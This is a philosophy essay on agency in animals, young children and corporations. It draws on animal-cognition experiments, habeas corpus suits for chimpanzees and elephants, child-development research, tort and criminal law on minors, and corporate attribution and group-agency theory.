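Mark Rowlands, in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), rejects the common view that animals never act for moral reasons. He calls a being a "moral subject" if moral considerations at least sometimes motivate it, and a "moral agent" only if it is also responsible for what it does. An animal might be a moral subject because it acts on emotions such as compassion. The emotion must respond reliably to the suffering that makes the situation bad and move the animal to help, but the animal doesn't need to think "this suffering is bad".

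Experiments by Jules Masserman and colleagues in 1964 are the sort of evidence he has in mind. Rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling either of two chains, one of which also gave an electric shock to another monkey in full view. Most of them came to prefer the other chain, although it brought less food, and one monkey pulled neither chain for twelve days. The experiment can't show whether the monkeys wanted to end the other monkey's pain or only to stop seeing it. If they only wanted to stop seeing it, we would still need to explain why the sight was unpleasant, and being distressed by another's pain is at least a large part of what people mean by compassion.

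Kantians object that an impulse becomes a moral reason only when its owner can examine it and decide whether to act on it. Rowlands replies that examining an impulse doesn't give anyone the control the objection requires. If a kind impulse can simply arise in a monkey, the thought "I should act on this impulse" can simply arise in a person, and a further thought about that thought would raise the same problem. This reply may prove too much, since it also seems to threaten blame for human adults. A less ambitious reply is that someone who pulls a stranger out of the path of a bus before having time to think has surely acted for a good reason, and that it was a good reason whether or not they examine it afterwards.

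The usual definition of moral agency combines acting on moral reasons with being open to praise or blame. If Rowlands is right, some animals meet only the first condition. They would still not be moral agents, because they would not be responsible, so they would remain counterexamples to the claim that goal pursuit entails moral agency. But it would no longer be safe to infer from the fact that nobody can blame an animal that it has no moral motives. The rat and its sugar would therefore be a better example than the monkeys of goal pursuit without any moral motivation.

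### Pigs on trial, and keepers who pay

Courts have nonetheless punished animals. In 1457 a court at Savigny in Burgundy condemned a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy. Her six piglets had blood on them, but the court spared them because nobody could prove that they had joined in. E. P. Evans collected many such stories in *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (1906), along with church proceedings against rats, weevils and locusts. If the court held the sow liable for her own act, she had a crude form of legal agency without moral agency.

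The French jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir, writing in the 1280s, called executing animals a waste of justice because they don't know good from evil. Modern historians have doubts about the evidence for the trials. Some of the best stories, such as Bartholomew Chassenée's defense of the rats of Autun, were probably exaggerated in retelling. Where good records survive, historians disagree about whether officials thought the animal guilty, wanted to frighten careless owners, or were ceremonially getting rid of a dangerous creature. If officials were only removing a danger, the animal was no more liable than a condemned building. The trials are therefore rather weak evidence that an animal has ever been a legal agent.

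Modern law avoids the problem by charging the harm to a human being. Under the English Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, generally has to pay for the damage it does even if the keeper took every precaution. For a dog or a horse, the keeper's strict liability depends, roughly, on having known that this particular animal had the trait that made it dangerous. Section 833 of the German Civil Code also makes keepers liable for injuries, but lets them off if the animal serves their trade or livelihood and they took proper care. In New York, the Court of Appeals ruled in *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025) that a person injured by a domestic animal can also sue its owner for ordinary carelessness. (Roman law had another option, in which the owner could hand over the animal instead of paying.)

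When a dog bites someone, its keeper pays for having kept a source of danger. The dog is not the keeper's agent, so the law doesn't treat the bite as the keeper's act in the way it can treat a director's signature as the company's. A court today may order a dangerous dog destroyed, but the owner is the party to the case, and the court doesn't convict the dog.

### Chimpanzees and elephants in court

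Since 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American nonprofit, has tried to win some animals a legal right of their own by petitioning for habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court examines whether someone's detention is lawful. The first appeal that a court discussed in full concerned Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owners kept him on their property in Gloversville, New York. Experts testified in writing that chimpanzees are autonomous and self-aware.

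In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Presiding Justice Peters (2014) rejected the petition because, she reasoned, society grants rights in exchange for its members' agreement to accept responsibilities. She held that it would be inappropriate to give chimpanzees a right to liberty because they can't bear legal duties or answer for their actions. Companies can be legal persons, she added, because they do bear duties. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, a lower court hearing a petition for two other chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, later held that it was bound by this ruling.

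Peters also relied on *Black's Law Dictionary*, which quotes the jurist John Salmond's definition of a person as any being that the law regards as capable of "rights and duties". Salmond had written "rights or duties". The Nonhuman Rights Project pointed out the error, and the dictionary's editor agreed to correct it. Under Salmond's wording, a being that has rights but no duties can be a person. Steven Wise, the organisation's founder, called the duties requirement unprecedented in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*.

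New York's highest court considered the question in the case of Happy, an elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) accepted that elephants are intelligent and treated their ability to learn, solve problems and feel empathy as essentially undisputed. But in her view these abilities did not entitle Happy to habeas corpus, which protects humans "because they are humans". She repeated the argument about duties, but relied at least as much on consequences. If an elephant could use the writ, she argued, courts would have no clear way to exclude dogs, pigs or chickens, and farming, medical research and pet ownership would come into question. She also noted that the writ is for people entitled to immediate release, whereas the petitioners wanted to move Happy to a sanctuary.

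Two judges dissented in *Breheny*. By DiFiore's account, Judge Rivera derived a right to liberty from autonomy, and DiFiore objected that a vast number of species might be autonomous. Judge Wilson argued that asking whether Happy is a "person" does not settle the case. Courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law then treated as property, so people without recognised legal status had sometimes obtained relief. He thought a court should at least hear evidence on whether Happy's interest in leaving outweighed the zoo's interest in keeping her. DiFiore called the comparison with enslaved people odious and said that Wilson's test would have judges decide where an animal would be better off instead of whether its confinement was legal.

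In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society and Bob Chastain* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled six to none against a similar suit on behalf of five elderly African elephants. The reasoning was narrower than in New York. Colorado's statute lets "any person" seek habeas corpus, and the judges took this to mean human beings, no matter how sophisticated an animal is. They thought the legislature would have said so if it had wanted to let animals sue. They also noted that American courts had denied all the organisation's habeas petitions.

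### Whether rights require duties

The slogan "no rights without duties" can mean two things. The first is that when one party has a right, another party has a matching duty. Your right not to be hit, for example, is largely my duty not to hit you. Wilson quotes an old New York case to this effect, and hardly anyone disputes it. The second meaning, which Peters needed, is the much stronger claim that whoever holds a right must also be able to bear duties. Wilson argues that this claim confuses those who can confer rights with those who can hold them.

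The stronger claim is false if it is meant to apply to each individual, because newborn babies have rights but can't bear duties. Peters replied in a footnote that some humans are less able to bear duties than others, but that humans collectively have this ability and chimpanzees don't. DiFiore likewise wrote that animals can be held accountable "neither individually nor collectively". This answer gives up the original argument, because it bases a baby's right to liberty on what other humans can do and no longer requires the holder of a right to be able to bear duties. Someone could still defend a rule that only members of a duty-bearing species get rights, but they would have to explain why the species is the group that counts. They couldn't do this by appealing to a bargain between its members, because babies haven't agreed to anything either.

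In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia, called her a non-human legal subject and ordered her transfer from the city's zoo to a sanctuary in Brazil. Nobody supposed that Cecilia had acquired any duties, so holding a legal right does not require being able to bear legal duties.

Animal welfare laws are a less convincing counterexample. New York punishes cruelty to animals and allows trusts for the care of pets, and the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Petition for Habeas Corpus* argues that the pet trust statute made those animals legal persons. But a duty can concern something without being owed to it, just as a law against defacing old paintings doesn't give the paintings rights. DiFiore read the welfare statutes this way, as duties people have in how they treat animals, and the statutes don't rule out her reading.

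Even a win in New York or Colorado would not have made an elephant a legal agent. Happy would have gained a single right and become, in Kurki's terms, a passive legal person, like the infant Mari. A nonprofit corporation chose to sue, hired the lawyers and proposed the sanctuary, and none of Happy's own actions, however intelligent, counted as a step in the case.

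## Young children: rights from birth, responsibility by degrees

Judges who denied a chimpanzee or an elephant the right to liberty had to explain why newborn babies have that right, since babies can't bear duties either. People often answer that babies grow up. Nearly every newborn becomes someone we can fairly blame, which a rat never does. No single birthday marks the change, so a child can have part of a form of agency while still acquiring the rest.

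### Control and the grasp of moral reasons

A toddler who tugs at a tablecloth and breaks a vase has caused the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causing something from being morally responsible for it. It gives the general capacity to evaluate reasons for acting as an example of a requirement for moral agency.

Most accounts also require some kind of control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), call the relevant kind "guidance control". The process that leads to the action must be the person's own and must respond to reasons. *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza’s View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* explains that they meant guidance control to be compatible with determinism, so it doesn't require that the person could have done otherwise.

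Fischer and Ravizza divide responding to reasons into recognising them and acting on them. They set a high standard for recognition, requiring the person to see a sensible pattern of reasons, including some moral ones. Their standard for action is much lower, and is met if the same process would have led the person to act differently for some sufficient reason. A man who stayed at home to watch football meets the standard for action if he would have driven his friend to hospital had the friend been dying.

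In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace says that moral responsibility requires the general powers to grasp and apply moral reasons and to govern one's conduct by them. He argues that it is unfair to hold people to a demand they can't understand or can't live up to.

A three-year-old has a fair amount of the first power. Judith Smetana reported in 1981 that children between about two and a half and five thought hitting another child was wrong even if their preschool had no rule against it. They were more willing to accept leaving toys in the wrong place if no rule forbade it. So they seem to see something wrong with hitting besides the fact that adults forbid it.

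Children take longer to learn to govern their conduct. In *I Should but I Won't* (2013), Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris gave children aged three to eight stickers that they could share with another child. Even the youngest said they ought to share equally, but they kept more for themselves. Children tended to divide the stickers evenly only at seven or eight. Fischer and Ravizza could perhaps count a three-year-old who sometimes shares as responsive enough to reasons, because their standard for action is so low. Wallace's test is harder for the same child to pass.

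### How blame can be partial

P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) approaches responsibility through feelings such as resentment and gratitude, which he calls reactive attitudes. If a man breaks a promise to a friend because a road flooded, the excuse removes the friend's resentment about that promise, but the friend still sees him as someone who could let him down. An exemption removes a person from ordinary blame altogether, at least for a time.

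Young children fall between the two groups. Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, highlights Strawson's remark that parents must compromise between managing a child and reacting to the child as they would to an adult, and that the compromise keeps shifting towards the adult reaction.

Some philosophers go further than Strawson and say that people are responsible *because* resentment towards them is appropriate. Shawn Wang objects that feelings are too crude to determine how responsible someone is. Suppose Henry and Heru both steal from Ann, and Heru has slightly less moral competence than Henry. Heru is then slightly less responsible, but Ann's anger can't vary by so small an amount. Carty agrees that responsibility comes in degrees, but replies that emotions are more finely graded than Wang supposes, citing how people's responses to children change as they grow.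 A mother may be a little crosser about a shove from her six-year-old than she was about the same shove a year earlier, but this doesn't show that anger can vary finely enough to match the difference between Heru and Henry.

Responsibility may also come in several kinds. In *Responsibility From the Margins*, Shoemaker distinguishes attributability, answerability and accountability, which concern, roughly, whether an act expresses someone's character, whether they can answer for their reasons, and whether others can fairly be angry with them. He developed the distinction for cases such as dementia and psychopathy, but it is useful for children too. A three-year-old who has hit his sister may begin to answer for it by explaining that she took his truck. But he may not yet have much of a character for the blow to express, a point that a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*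 makes about very young children in general.

Brandenburg argues in *Consequentialism and the Responsibility of Children* that one can hold a child to a norm without holding the child responsible for the wrong. A father who makes his daughter return a stolen toy is asking her to keep learning the rule, and he needn't think she deserves to suffer for breaking it. If this is right, the fact that parents scold three-year-olds is rather weak evidence that three-year-olds are blameworthy.

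### Touching a picture to see a cartoon

The devaluation test, which rats pass, makes it less obvious that small children pursue goals. In 2008 Klossek, Russell and Dickinson taught children to touch two pictures on a screen, each of which started clips from a different cartoon. They then played the clips from one cartoon repeatedly until the children were tired of it. Finally, the children could touch either picture, but neither started a clip.

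Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, report that children aged 27 to 37 months and 37 to 48 months favoured the picture that had produced the cartoon they still liked. Those aged 16 to 27 months did not, although they had learned what the pictures did and had also come to prefer one cartoon to the other. In a simpler version by other researchers, children learned only one action, and the experimenters then made its result more attractive. The 24-month-olds performed the action more often than a comparison group, but the 14- and 19-month-olds did not.

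In their review, Jacquey and colleagues conclude that children become capable of truly goal-directed action only at about two. Taken literally, this would mean that a rat is a goal-directed agent but a one-year-old is not, which is hard to believe. The younger children may have wanted the better cartoon and known how to get it, but failed to hold back the other response. Jacquey and colleagues themselves suggest that growing powers of inhibition may partly explain the change.

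Younger infants do things that look purposeful. Many seven-month-olds pull a cloth to bring a toy within reach, and ten-month-olds who press a button look for the video before it appears. A learned link between a sight and a movement could explain each of these, just as it could explain a rat's lever press. It explains less convincingly why a one-year-old crawls towards a biscuit, points at it and then cries for it. All three are ways of getting the biscuit, so the child would probably meet Bennett's unity condition for pursuing a goal.

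Older children can also act out of habit. A later experiment trained 42 three- and four-year-olds. Half could always choose between two pictures during training, and half saw only one at a time. When one cartoon had become boring, only the children who had been free to choose touched its picture less. As with the mice, the test applies to particular behaviours.

A three-year-old can therefore pass a strict test of goal pursuit while only partly meeting the conditions for blame. The rat is still the better counterexample to the claim that goal pursuit entails moral agency, because it is clearly not a moral agent, while the extent of a child's moral agency is open to dispute.

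### Whether babies prefer helpers

Some psychologists think moral judgment begins much earlier than this. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a character trying to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either the second or the third, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the one that had helped.

Other laboratories have had trouble repeating this finding. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, used a related puppet show in which the protagonist tries to open a box. In the original version, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. In the two repeats, 15 of 24 and then 12 of 24 did, and neither result differed significantly from chance.

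Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with animations supplied by Hamlin's group and a procedure that Hamlin had checked. Of 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, 16 reached for the helper. If three in four infants really preferred helpers, 16 or fewer in a sample of 32 would choose the helper only about once in 500 tries. The infants were older than those in 2007 and watched a fixed number of scenes on a screen, whereas the 2007 infants watched a live show until they lost interest. These differences might matter, although 23 of 32 infants had chosen the helper when Hamlin's laboratory used the same animations.

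The largest test came from the ManyBabies project, in which many laboratories run the same experiment. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories and could use the data from 567. In the hill scene, 49.34% preferred the helper. In a version where the thing on the hill was an inanimate object, 55.85% preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. (A *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*” later that year changed a statistical detail but none of the conclusions.)

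Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, did find a preference, using a different scene and measure. In the scene, a bear drops its ball, and one rabbit gives it back while another runs off with it. Twenty-four 11-month-olds watched over a video call, then saw both rabbits together for 30 seconds. They looked at the helper for an average of 10.1 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

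This result is strong but comes from a small sample, and it doesn't overturn the ManyBabies result, since looking at a rabbit is different from reaching for a shape. Woo and colleagues cite pooled analyses in which the overall preference still appears despite the failed replications. But Schlingloff and colleagues note that one such analysis found larger effects in studies by Hamlin and her collaborators than in studies by independent laboratories. If infants have the preference, it is probably weaker or more dependent on the scene than the 2007 figures suggested.

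The infants in the 2026 study also had difficulty when a rabbit behaved inconsistently. When it acted one way four times and then the opposite way once, only one of several analyses showed a preference for the more helpful rabbit. No analysis showed that preference when the inconsistent act came first.

Even a reliable preference for helpers would not make a baby a moral agent, because moral agency requires guiding one's own conduct, not just responding to someone else's. An infant who prefers the generous rabbit may grab another child's ball a minute later, and these experiments don't test whether it could see a reason not to. A preference also need not be a moral judgment. Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare reported in 2018 that bonobos shown similar scenes tended to prefer the *hinderer*, perhaps because they took it to be dominant. The bonobos could tell the two characters apart without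 disapproving of either, and a baby might like helpers only because they are useful.

### Property, lawsuits and contracts

Like Kurki's infant Mari, a baby has rights that others must administer. It can inherit money on the day it is born. Under the German Civil Code, a child who was in the womb when someone died can inherit from that person if the child is later born alive. In England, a child can own money and goods, but another person must hold the legal title to land on its behalf. When an adult sues on behalf of an injured baby, any compensation belongs to the baby.

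A child's agreement to a contract has some legal effect, though mostly on the other party. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a minor who agrees to buy something can usually back out, but the adult who sold it can't. However, minors must pay a reasonable price for "necessaries", such as food and clothing that they actually need. In *Nash v Inman* (1908), a tailor sued a Cambridge undergraduate, then legally a minor, over clothes that included eleven fancy waistcoats. The tailor lost because the student already had plenty of clothes.

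Under German law, children under seven cannot make contracts. From seven to seventeen, they generally need a parent's consent, but they can accept something that brings only a legal benefit, such as an ordinary gift. They can also make a binding purchase by paying for it with pocket money their parents let them spend.

A minor who isn't bound by a contract can still be liable for harm, but English courts limit when the other party can sue in tort (for a civil wrong) instead of for breach of contract. In *Jennings v Rundall* (1799), a minor had hired a horse and ridden it too hard, and the court wouldn't let the owner avoid the rule protecting minors from contract claims by suing in tort. In *Burnard v Haggis* (1863), an undergraduate who was a minor hired a mare on the understanding that nobody would jump her. A friend jumped her with his permission, and she was fatally injured. The student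 had to pay, because the jumping was outside anything the contract allowed.

### The five-year-old and the lawn chair

Even a very young child may be liable for harm. In July 1951 Brian Dailey, aged five years and nine months, moved a lawn chair in Ruth Garratt's garden. She tried to sit where it had been, fell and broke her hip. She sued Brian himself for battery, which roughly means intentionally and unlawfully touching someone, including by making them fall. A witness said that he had pulled the chair away on purpose. The trial judge instead believed that Brian had wanted to sit in it, noticed too late that she was about to sit down and tried to push it back. The judge therefore dismissed the claim.

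In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), the Supreme Court of Washington accepted that a child of five could commit a battery. It sent the case back because the trial judge had not clearly decided what Brian knew when he moved the chair. In battery, a person intends a contact if they act to bring it about or know with substantial certainty that it will happen. Brian would be liable if he knew that Garratt was about to sit down, even if he meant no harm and wasn't playing a joke. His age mattered only as evidence of what he could have known. The trial judge then found that he did know, and awarded Garratt $11,000. The Supreme Court upheld the award in 1956.

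The court didn't need to find Brian blameworthy, because it was deciding who should bear the cost of a broken hip. If he didn't pay, Garratt would, and she had done nothing wrong. The court didn't have to decide whether he understood why it is bad to hurt people, or whether he could have resisted the wish to sit down. Liability did require him to understand a simple fact about chairs, so a newborn who scratched a nurse would not have been liable.

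In *Ellis v. D'Angelo* (1953), a babysitter said that a four-year-old had pushed her over and broken her arms. The California court held that a child of four could be liable for battery but was too young to be negligent. Battery requires only that the child intended the push, while a child can be negligent only if they are able to foresee a risk and take care to avoid it.

Under the German Civil Code, by contrast, a child under seven isn't responsible for harm they cause, although a court can sometimes order the child to pay if fairness demands it. But *Garratt*, like the law of American slavery, shows that someone can be liable without being able to make a binding contract. Brian's legal status was somewhere between those of the infant Mari and the adult Solveig in Kurki's examples.

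The boy is a less clear example of legal agency without moral agency. A child of nearly six has some grasp of moral reasons, so someone could say that he was a moral agent to a degree and that the case is not a counterexample. The case still shows that the rule for battery did not depend on whether he had that grasp.

### When the state can punish a child

Criminal conviction usually expresses blame, so one would expect the law to require more of a child before convicting than before ordering compensation. Most countries first set a minimum age of criminal responsibility, which is ten in England and Wales and fourteen in Germany. Scotland raised its minimum from eight to twelve under a 2019 act that came fully into force in 2021. In 2019 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child encouraged countries to set the minimum at fourteen or higher.

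These ages also change with politics. Australia's Northern Territory raised its minimum from ten to twelve in 2023 and lowered it back to ten in 2024, after a change of government. Eleven-year-olds there gained immunity from prosecution and then lost it, with no change in what children of that age understand.

Some legal systems also assess the individual child. The old common-law rule protected children under seven from all criminal liability, and presumed that those from seven to thirteen were incapable of crime unless the prosecution proved that the child knew the act was seriously wrong and not merely naughty. In *C v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1995), a twelve-year-old boy ran away when police found him using a crowbar on a motorcycle's chain. The House of Lords held that this didn't prove he knew the act was seriously wrong, since a child may also run away after doing something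 merely naughty.

Parliament abolished the presumption for England and Wales in 1998, but most of Australia keeps a version of it for children under fourteen. Germany requires a court to find that a defendant aged fourteen to seventeen was mature enough to see that the act was wrong and to act accordingly. These two requirements are close to Wallace's two powers. A fixed minimum age is cruder, but it spares a six-year-old a trial over whether she understood that what she did was wrong.

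The law also doesn't grant these capacities in a single order. An English twelve-year-old can be guilty of theft but can't bind herself to an ordinary phone contract. A German eight-year-old can make a binding purchase with his pocket money but can't be held criminally responsible until he is 14. So criminal responsibility doesn't require a general ability to make contracts, and some contracts can bind a child who isn't criminally responsible. Whether a child is a legal agent therefore depends on which capacity is in question.

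## Corporations: full legal agents whose moral agency is disputed

An English company has legal powers from its first day, whereas a child acquires them over many years. The company can own a warehouse, borrow against it, sue the tenant and owe tax on the rent. Nobody seriously doubts that companies are legal agents, but philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether they also have goals of their own and whether anyone can fairly blame them for what they do.

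### A separate person from the first day

The leading case is the House of Lords' *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897). In 1892 Aron Salomon, a longtime Whitechapel bootmaker, sold his business to a new company for about £39,000. The Companies Act 1862 required seven members, so his wife, his daughter and four of his sons took one share each, and Salomon came to hold the other 20,001. He took £10,000 of the price in debentures (loans secured on the company's assets), which put him ahead of the company's unsecured creditors. The company failed after strikes and a slump in the boot trade. It owed £7,733 to unsecured creditors, who would get nothing if Salomon's debentures were valid.

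The trial judge thought the company was only Salomon's agent, so he had to cover its debts. The Court of Appeal also ruled against him. One of its judges said Parliament had meant companies to have seven independent members with minds of their own, not one trader and six puppets.

The House of Lords reversed the decision. Lord Halsbury found it contradictory for the trial judge to treat the company as Salomon's agent, because a company that existed in law would own the business itself, and one that didn't exist couldn't be anyone's agent. Lord Macnaghten wrote that the company was "a different person altogether" from those who had formed it, and that it had "no period of minority". The Act did not require the members to be independent or to have minds of their own, so the company was validly formed once the seven had signed and registered the right document.

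### How a company signs, knows and commits crimes

A company can act only through people, so the law needs rules about whose acts count as the company's. The Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand, sorts these rules into three layers. The primary rules come from the company's constitution and from company law, and might provide that a majority vote of the board counts as the company's decision. The ordinary law of agency then lets the board authorise other people to act for the company, so that a purchasing clerk can buy paper without a board meeting.

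An officer can bind the company even while cheating it. In a 1971 English case, a company secretary hired Rolls-Royces and Jaguars in his employer's name and drove them himself. The company had to pay because company secretaries normally have authority to hire cars.

The third layer is for statutes that the other two don't fit, such as the one in *Meridian*. Koo, the chief investment officer of a fund manager in Hong Kong, secretly used money it managed in a scheme to take over a New Zealand company. As a result, his employer briefly held a large stake, and New Zealand law required it to give notice as soon as it knew about the stake. Its board and managing director knew nothing. The Privy Council held that the company knew because Koo, who had acquired the shares with its authority, knew. If only the board's knowledge had counted, companies could have avoided the duty by keeping their boards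 ignorant.

Lord Hoffmann, who gave the Privy Council's judgment, said that "there is in fact no such thing as the company as such", only the applicable rules. On this view, to say that a company can't do something means that there is no one whose doing it would count as the company's act.

Because the rules of attribution serve particular purposes, the same act can count as the company's in one lawsuit but not in another. In *Bilta v Nazir* (2015), liquidators sued a company's directors and their alleged accomplices in the company's name, alleging that the directors had used the company for a tax fraud that left it unable to pay its debts. Some of the alleged accomplices replied that the directors' fraud was the company's own, so the company could not sue over it. The UK Supreme Court refused to attribute the fraud to the company in that claim, although it might well do so if an outsider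 were suing the company. This difference suggests that courts do not attribute acts to a company by finding out what it actually had in mind.

Crimes are harder to attribute to a company, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. In 1915 Lord Haldane looked for the person who was the company's "directing mind and will", a test that protected large companies for decades. When a Tesco shop charged full price for washing powder that its posters advertised at a discount, the House of Lords ruled in 1971 that the shop's manager was too junior to count as Tesco itself, so the company escaped conviction. A lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018) describes how *Meridian* later displaced Haldane's phrase from its canonical position. American federal courts have been stricter since 1909. They can convict a company for a crime that any employee commits within the scope of the job and at least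 partly for the company's benefit.

English law moved some way in that direction with section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June. If a senior manager commits any offence while acting within actual or apparent authority, the company commits it too. The test previously covered only certain economic crimes (Hargreaves 2026, *Section 250*). Prosecutors don't have to show that the company authorised the crime or knew about it, according to an article on Mondaq. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*), good compliance procedures are no defence, and a company can be guilty even if it was the manager's victim. A company can therefore be guilty of a crime it did everything it reasonably could to prevent, so a conviction under section 250 is poor evidence that the company deserves blame.

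### A company that does nothing

Some firms register companies in bulk and keep them for customers who need one quickly. Suppose such a firm registers Larkfield 212 Ltd, with one share and one director, and nobody buys it. It has no staff, no bank account and no plans, but it has the same legal capacities as a busy manufacturer. It can own land, make contracts and sue. If the director forgets to file accounts showing that it did no business, the company itself owes a penalty, starting at £150.

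Larkfield has no goals on any of the accounts that a thermostat might satisfy. Unlike a thermostat, it does nothing, so it has no behaviour that a goal could organise or that anyone could predict by supposing that it wants something. It can't act on moral reasons either. It is therefore a legal agent but neither a goal-directed agent nor a moral one, and it is a counterexample to the claims that legal agency entails goal pursuit and that it entails moral agency.

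A sleeping man does nothing, as Larkfield does, but he is still an agent because he wants to catch the morning train and believes that it leaves at eight, which explains what he will do when the alarm rings. Larkfield has no wants or beliefs that would explain what it does later.

Larkfield's director can act for the company without giving it goals of its own. If the director signed a lease in Larkfield's name, the law would count the signature as Larkfield's act, but the reasons for signing would still be the director's. One person can also be the director of two hundred such companies without having any aim for any of them. Attribution works only for legal purposes, so treating the director's aims as Larkfield's own for every purpose would assume what the argument is supposed to prove.

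### Whether a working company has goals

An airline or a brewery is a better candidate for moral agency. Peter French, who began the modern debate with "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), thought that companies have intentions because of what he called their internal decision structure. This consists of an organisational chart, which sets out who reports to whom and who may decide what, and a set of rules for when a decision counts as the company's. As Fourie describes it, the structure subordinates and combines what individuals intend and do into a corporate decision.

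Suppose a brewery's analyst recommends a new plant, the finance director trims the budget, and the board approves the plant because it fits the brewery's policy of expanding abroad. The analyst may have wanted a promotion and a board member may have wanted to go home, but French would still say that the brewery is building the plant in order to expand abroad.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, applies his general definition of an agent to groups, so they too need something like beliefs and desires and a capacity to act on them. His argument that some groups meet these conditions goes through explanation. Economists predict what firms will do by treating them as maximising profit, and scholars of international relations often treat states as strategic players. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, he argues, we have a provisional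 reason to think it really has that property, just as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. Pedestrians on a street don't qualify, because nothing about them is easier to explain if we treat them as a single agent. Neither do workers on strike, whose cooperation we can explain one worker at a time. (A group can meet the conditions without being a company, or having any standing in law.)

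The weak point is the claim that we can't explain what a company does without attributing goals to it. A sceptic will say that "the brewery wants to expand" is shorthand for what its managers want. But if everyone who voted for the expansion has retired and their successors are still buying sites in Poland, the policy explains the purchases better than any list of people does. This is close to Dennett's point about the stockbroker.

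Working companies also do rather well on the tests of goal-directed behaviour that psychologists use on rats. A brewery that decides to stop making alcohol can cancel its order for hops without first having to take a delivery and find that it has no use for them. It can pursue the same profit by cutting prices, moving a factory or lobbying a minister, which should satisfy Bennett's unity condition. Companies also have habits, such as continuing to produce a monthly report that nobody has read for years.

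### A board that votes against its members

*Group Agency* (2011), by List and Philip Pettit, gives another reason for thinking that a group's attitudes are more than shorthand for its members'. For example, the three directors of a ferry company might have to decide whether to fit a warning light that tells the captain when the bow doors are open. They might agree that the company should buy the light if and only if the doors are a serious danger and the light would work reliably, but disagree about whether those conditions are met.

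| Director | Are the doors a serious danger? | Would the light work? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brook | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes (2–1)** | **Yes (2–1)** | **No (2–1)** |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each director's own views are consistent. If the board adopts all three majority views, it will believe that the doors are dangerous and that the light would work, but also that it should not buy the light, which violates a principle that everyone accepts. It can avoid this by voting only on the two premises and letting the conclusion follow. The company then buys the light, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

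The clash need not be rare. On a board of three, it occurs when one director accepts both premises and the other two each reject a different one, and there are six ways to assign those roles. If the directors answered by tossing coins, there would be 64 equally likely sets of answers, so the clash would occur about 9% of the time. For a very large board answering the same way, the figure approaches 25%.

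The example becomes more extreme if the light must also be affordable, and Brook and Chen think it is but Avery doesn't. Each director now rejects one of the three premises, so they all think the company should not buy the light. But each premise still passes by two votes to one, so a board that votes on premises will buy the light anyway.

Other voting rules don't get rid of the difficulty. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can do all of the following: accept any combination of consistent individual views, give every member equal weight, settle every question by the same method, using only the members' answers to that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments. To be consistent, a group therefore has to let its view on one question depend on its views on others. List accepts that the members' attitudes, taken together, still determine the group's, but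 he denies that one can work out the group's view on the light just from the members' views on the light.

The example shows that a company's judgment isn't always what most of its members think about the matter. Some people take it to prove more, but a spreadsheet, which has no mind, would reach the same result if it counted the votes on each premise.

### The case for blaming the company

The *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly two hundred people. The ferry had sailed with its bow doors open because the man who should have closed them was asleep and the captain could not see them from the bridge. Captains assumed that the doors were shut unless someone told them otherwise, and managers ashore had turned down requests for a warning light. The official inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company. But the prosecution of the company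 for manslaughter collapsed in 1990, because the court could convict the company only if someone senior enough to be its directing mind was guilty, and it found no such person.

List uses the ferry, an example he takes from Pettit, to illustrate a "responsibility gap", where the blame that individuals deserve seems to add up to less than the harm warrants. He does not infer that the company must therefore be responsible. A hurricane also does damage for which nobody is to blame, and we don't blame the hurricane. Only something with the right capacities can be responsible, and his argument and Pettit's is that some companies have them. It runs roughly as follows:

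1. Some groups are agents, and they face choices between morally better and worse options.
2. Some of these groups can judge their options morally, and can get the information they need to do so.
3. Some of these can also control what they do in light of those judgments.
4. It is fair to hold responsible any agent that meets all of these conditions.

Anyone who accepts that the ferry company was an agent has to accept the rest of premise 1, because choosing between punctuality and safety is a moral choice. The dispute about premise 1 is therefore only about whether companies have goals.

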